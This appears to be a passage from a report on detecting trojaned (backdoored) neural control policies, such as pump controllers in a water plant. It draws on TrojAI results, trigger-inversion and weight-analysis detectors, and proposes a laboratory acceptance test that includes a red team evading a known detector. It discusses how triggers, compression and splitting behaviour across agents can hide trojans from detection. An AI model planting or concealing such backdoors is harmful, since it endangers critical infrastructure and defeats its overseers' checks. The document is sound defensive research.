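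Reese and colleagues acknowledge that "exploration into more advanced attack strategies was limited" for the policies in TrojAI's rounds, and they list adaptive triggers and cryptographically secure trojans among topics for future research. Much of what a round with adaptive attackers would need already exists, since teams submitted their detectors as self-contained programs. NIST could give those programs to a separate group of attackers, require their trojans to keep a high attack success rate, and measure how many the detectors still catch at thresholds fixed in advance.

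## How far do benchmark results apply to a controller in a real plant?

Most of the high detection rates on control policies came from detectors that had learned from dozens or hundreds of policies labelled as clean or trojaned. A competition's organisers can train as many of these as they like, but a water company that buys a pump policy probably has no other policy for the same pumps, and certainly no labelled collection. A real plant also differs from the benchmarks in its sensors, its physics and the neural networks that control it.

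### Sensors, water and networks

Three of TrojAI's four environments encode the scene in whole numbers, and every policy in a round uses the same encoding. A pump policy receives continuous, noisy readings, such as tank levels and pressures, so Safety Gymnasium is the closest benchmark. Differences in units can distort the results of a detector that measures how actions respond to observations. If one supplier's policy takes the tank level in metres and another's takes it in centimetres, the same behaviour gives rates of change that differ by a factor of 100. A tester would have to convert all policies to common units first.

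The policy's own actions can also remove the trigger. Suppose the trigger is low pressure at one junction and high pressure at another. The trojaned policy switches on the pumps to flood the tank, the low pressure rises, and the trigger disappears. If the tank has 500 cubic metres free and gains 100 an hour, flooding it takes five hours. A network that receives only the current readings would return to normal behaviour long before then, unless the attacker kept restoring the trigger. A network with memory could continue flooding the tank, just as the policies in Colorful Memory had to remember a pattern of wall colours that was no longer in view.

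A trigger search is harder when the harm develops slowly. Ten moves are enough to make a simulated humanoid fall, but if a pump policy acts every five minutes, ten moves cover only 50 minutes, which may be too short for the damage to show. The search also has to account for the plant's other protections. If a separate float switch stops the pumps when the tank is full, a policy that tries to flood the tank may do little damage, and one that drains it may be more dangerous.

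An attacker can't make the sensors show arbitrary readings. Opening a hydrant changes the pressure at many junctions at once, and a tank's level cannot jump. TrojAI's evaluators faced a similar constraint in their rounds on malware classifiers. Reese and colleagues report that the evaluators kept a triggered PDF sample only if its altered features still corresponded to a valid file. For network traffic, they confined triggers to the part of each packet that carries content, so that the headers stayed valid.

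A hydraulic simulator could do the same for a pump policy by rejecting combinations of readings that the pipes cannot produce. But an attacker who has broken into the signal between sensor and controller can send impossible readings, like those in LavaWorld's triggers. A tester therefore needs to search for triggers both with and without the physical limits and report the results separately, because a trigger that requires tampering with the signal calls for a different defence from one that can be produced by opening a hydrant.

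Network design matters most for weight analysis. An engineer may compress a policy to fit the plant's hardware, by removing connections or storing each weight with fewer digits. Reese and colleagues warn that this can change the weights in ways that imitate or hide a trojan. They also found that, with the dataset and trigger held fixed, detection became less accurate as models grew, although larger models give a detector more features to learn from, so it needs more examples. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* suggests using networks no larger than the task needs, a defence it did not test. A buyer could put a size limit in the contract at little cost.

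A traffic system can have a separate policy at each junction, and Reese and colleagues expect trojans to be harder to identify in groups of agents, especially if the agents can divide the harmful behaviour among themselves. Each policy might then look harmless to a detector that examines it alone.

### Detection with few or no reference policies

The linear weight classifier generally needs about 50 training models with the same architecture as the model being examined. Huster and colleagues define "the same architecture" as the same types and arrangement of layers, with weight tensors of the same sizes, but they allow a few tensors to differ in size and leave those out.

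That allowance would be harder to rely on with pump policies from different towns. The number of sensors sets the size of the first layer, and the number of pumps sets the size of the last. Four pumps give 16 possible actions, and five give 32. In a policy with two hidden layers, leaving out the first and last layers keeps only the connections between the hidden layers and a few small tensors. These remaining weights would also come from policies trained on different pipe systems, and the classifier has already failed in a round where the training and test models differed too much.

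The alternative is to train labelled reference policies for the plant in question. Nearly all of the work is in producing these, and examining a new policy afterwards is quick. A weight-analysis detector from the ICSI team had an AUC of 0.99 on LavaWorld and 0.95 on Randomized LavaWorld. It evaluated all the models in about 10 minutes in one round and 17 minutes in the other.

A buyer that can train dozens of good clean pump policies for this plan could install one of them instead of buying the supplier's. The plan makes more sense if the supplier has better data or a better training method, or if a laboratory does the work for many buyers. Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations have a dedicated red team or a certification body test models before they go into critical systems.

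Fewer than 50 examples can sometimes be enough. With sorted weights, Huster and colleagues needed only 20 training networks to reach an AUC above 0.95 on their small classifiers of clothing images. But one team trained all of those networks on one dataset, and a supplier's policy would not come from the laboratory that trained the reference set.

TrojAI tried to make the number of training models much smaller, in some later rounds just one clean and one trojaned model. NIST's *llm-pretrain-apr2024* describes a similar round on language models. It had two training models, both trojaned, but competitors could find clean models in a public repository. The test set had 12 models, and a detector could run for up to 30 minutes on each.

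Detectors from Purdue University and SRI both had an AUC of 1.00 in that round. If half of the 12 models were trojaned, random guessing would rank them perfectly only once in 924 attempts, so luck is unlikely to explain the scores. But these trojans had a weakness that a trojan in a pump policy would not share. Their triggers and responses were fixed phrases, and the models had been trained on them so often that they tended to output them. For example, given the word "mercury", a model with the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would output the other two words. A pump policy's trigger would be made of sensor readings, and the policy outputs only pump settings, so it cannot output its trigger.

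The round also shows how hard it is to set a threshold with so few examples. Both detectors ranked the models in the right order, but their probabilities left some uncertainty about where the trojaned ones began. Their cross-entropies were 0.32 and 0.28, about what a detector would get by always giving the right answer a probability of 73% or 76%.

There is less evidence for control policies. Randomized LavaWorld began with one example policy, as Majurski announced, but its best scores may come from later stages with more training policies. SRI's Jacobian detector did well early on, probably because it used labelled policies from LavaWorld. A laboratory might similarly use labelled pump policies from another town if the sensors and the feared harm were similar.

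Some methods need no reference policies. Researchers at the University of California San Diego look for an outlier within a single network. If a trigger makes a classifier give the same answer to every input, the final layer's weights for that answer tend to have an unusually large sum, at least in common designs where the values entering that layer cannot be negative. A tester could compare the sums of the 16 sets of final-layer weights in a four-pump policy. This would probably miss a trojan that used several pump settings in turn, and the tester would have almost nothing to compare in a policy that outputs two pump speeds.

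A trigger search also needs no reference policies, except to measure its false-positive rate.

### A test on a simulated phone network

Chen and colleagues tested their search on a policy that resembles an infrastructure controller. It assigns phones to base stations and allocates power in a simulated mobile network. On the trojans that seldom responded to their triggers, the search had a success rate of 74%, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points.

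Detection success also depended on where the phones were. Chen and colleagues grouped the tests by the best data rate a phone could get in normal use, with six trojaned policies in each group. For distant phones, with rates below 0.5 gigabytes per second, their search succeeded 72% of the time and PolicyCleanse succeeded 40% of the time. For nearby phones, with rates above 5 gigabytes per second, the two methods did about equally well, and the strong normal signal hid some of the trigger's effect.

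The plant's state at the start of a search could also affect whether the search detects a trojan. A trojan that floods a tank will do so quickly if the tank is nearly full, but a short search that starts with an empty tank may end before the tank overflows. Testers should therefore start searches at different tank levels, times of day and seasons.

Chen and colleagues also used the triggers they found to protect the running network. When a phone behaves like a known trigger, their program simulates 50 alternative actions one step ahead and replaces the policy's action with the best one. This took 26 milliseconds on average, fast enough for a control loop that allows between 10 milliseconds and a second. Data rates recovered to more than 11.5 gigabytes per second, compared with 12.1 for a clean policy.

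Control decisions at a pump station can take minutes, so speed would be less of a problem, but looking one step ahead would not reveal an overflow five hours away. At five-minute steps, the program would have to look 60 steps ahead. Chen and colleagues argue that their method tolerates moderate errors in the simulator because it looks only a short way ahead. That argument is weaker for a slow plant, where small errors in predicted demand can add up over hours.

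Failure is also easy to define in the phone network, since a phone either loses its connection or doesn't. Results from it can't be carried over to water, power, buildings or traffic, where harm may build up gradually. Ashcraft and colleagues cite demonstrations of trojans in controllers for vehicles and traffic, which show that the threat extends to those systems but not how often a detector would catch such an attack. Measuring that requires testing the detector on policies for the plant in question.

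### An acceptance test for one pump policy

Suppose a group of water companies asks an independent laboratory to examine a supplier's control policy for a four-pump station. The laboratory has a hydraulic simulator of the town, and the contract requires the supplier to hand over the policy's parameters, neural network design and training recipe.

The companies first list the harms they care about, such as a flooded tank, a loss of pressure and excessive wear on the pumps. They then set a measurable limit for each harm in the simulator.

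The laboratory then trains its own policies from the supplier's recipe. It varies the random starting weights, the length of training and a few settings, and it matches these between clean and trojaned policies so that the detector can't use them to tell the two apart. If the supplier compresses the policy before delivery, the laboratory compresses its own policies in the same way.

| Policies | Number | Use |
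|---|---|---|
| Clean | 50 | Training the detector |
| Trojaned, triggered by pressures at two junctions | 50 | Training the detector |
| Clean | 100 | Setting the threshold |
| Clean | 100 | Measuring false alarms |
| Trained with the trigger but with the normal reward | 60 | Checking whether mere exposure to a trigger causes alarms |
| Trojaned, triggered by pressures at two other junctions | 60 | Measuring detection of a familiar type |
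| Trojaned, triggered by a sequence of demand readings | 60 | Measuring detection of a withheld type |
| Trojaned, triggered by impossible readings from a hacked sensor | 60 | Measuring detection of a withheld type |
| Trojaned by altering a finished clean policy | 60 | Measuring detection of a withheld method |
| Trojaned by a red team | 60 | Measuring detection when the attacker knows the detector |

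That makes 660 policies, but producing them could take many more training runs, because many attempts to plant a trojan fail. At Randomized LavaWorld's success rate, the 350 trojaned policies would take about 2,600 runs, and the whole test about 2,900. If each run took ten hours on one machine, a laboratory with 100 machines would need three to twelve days, depending on how many attempts failed. Writing a good simulator and checking the trojans would probably take far longer.

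The water companies first decide how many false alarms they can accept, because they will have to deal with the consequences of both false alarms and missed trojans. If they accept false alarms on about one clean policy in a hundred, the laboratory sets the threshold just above the highest score among the 100 clean policies reserved for this purpose. It records the threshold before anyone runs the detector on the final test policies. Neither the detector's developer nor the supplier has a say, since the developer gains from a high detection rate and the supplier gains if its policy passes.

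The detector could combine two methods. Reese and colleagues suggest screening policies quickly with weight analysis, then verifying any it flags with trigger inversion. The inversion step would give the companies a trigger to replay in the simulator, but the detector would still miss any trojan that the first screen missed. For a single purchase, the laboratory can run both methods on every policy. It should then set the threshold for the combined verdict and fix the number of searches in advance.

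A separate red team receives the detector, the threshold and the simulator, and may run the detector as often as it likes. The trojaned policies it builds must do the normal job as well as the clean ones, and their triggers must cause one of the listed harms in at least, say, 80% of trials. The team must also state what an attacker would have to do to produce each trigger, such as open a hydrant or take over two sensors.

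If all 60 policies used the same trick, the detection rate would mostly show how well the detector catches that trick, so several people should build the policies independently. If the developers change the detector after seeing the results, the red team gets the new version and builds another 60 policies. Otherwise the published rate would describe a detector that the red team had never seen.

The laboratory examines the supplier's policy last. Before giving a verdict, it checks whether the policy's weights and normal behaviour fall within the range of the reference policies. If they do not, perhaps because the supplier departed from its stated recipe, the error rates may not apply. The laboratory should then report that it cannot assess the policy, rather than pass it or report a trojan.

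The laboratory publishes a separate detection rate for each type of trojan, along with its margin of error and the attack success rate. If the detector catches all 60 trojans of one type, the laboratory can claim with 95% confidence that the detector catches at least 95% of trojans made that way. If it catches 57, the observed rate is 95%, but the true rate could be as low as about 88%.

If the detector raised no false alarms on 100 policies without trojans, that would support a claim that its false alarm rate is below 3%. One false alarm would support a claim of below 5%. The report should also give the threshold, the starting states and length of the searches, and the results for the policies trained with the trigger but the normal reward.

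Even a perfect result would not establish a false-positive rate below 0.1%, because a hundred clean policies are far too few. It also would not cover harms the companies forgot to list, tricks the red team did not think of, or triggers that depend on something missing from the simulator, such as a sticking valve. The laboratory would also need an estimate of the base rate to state the chance that the supplier's policy is trojaned.

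The verdict also applies only to the file that the laboratory examined. If the supplier retrains the policy after the town adds a district, the companies have a new file to test. The laboratory can reuse its detector only if the new policies still resemble the old reference set. A fifth pump would double the number of actions, so the laboratory would need a new detector.
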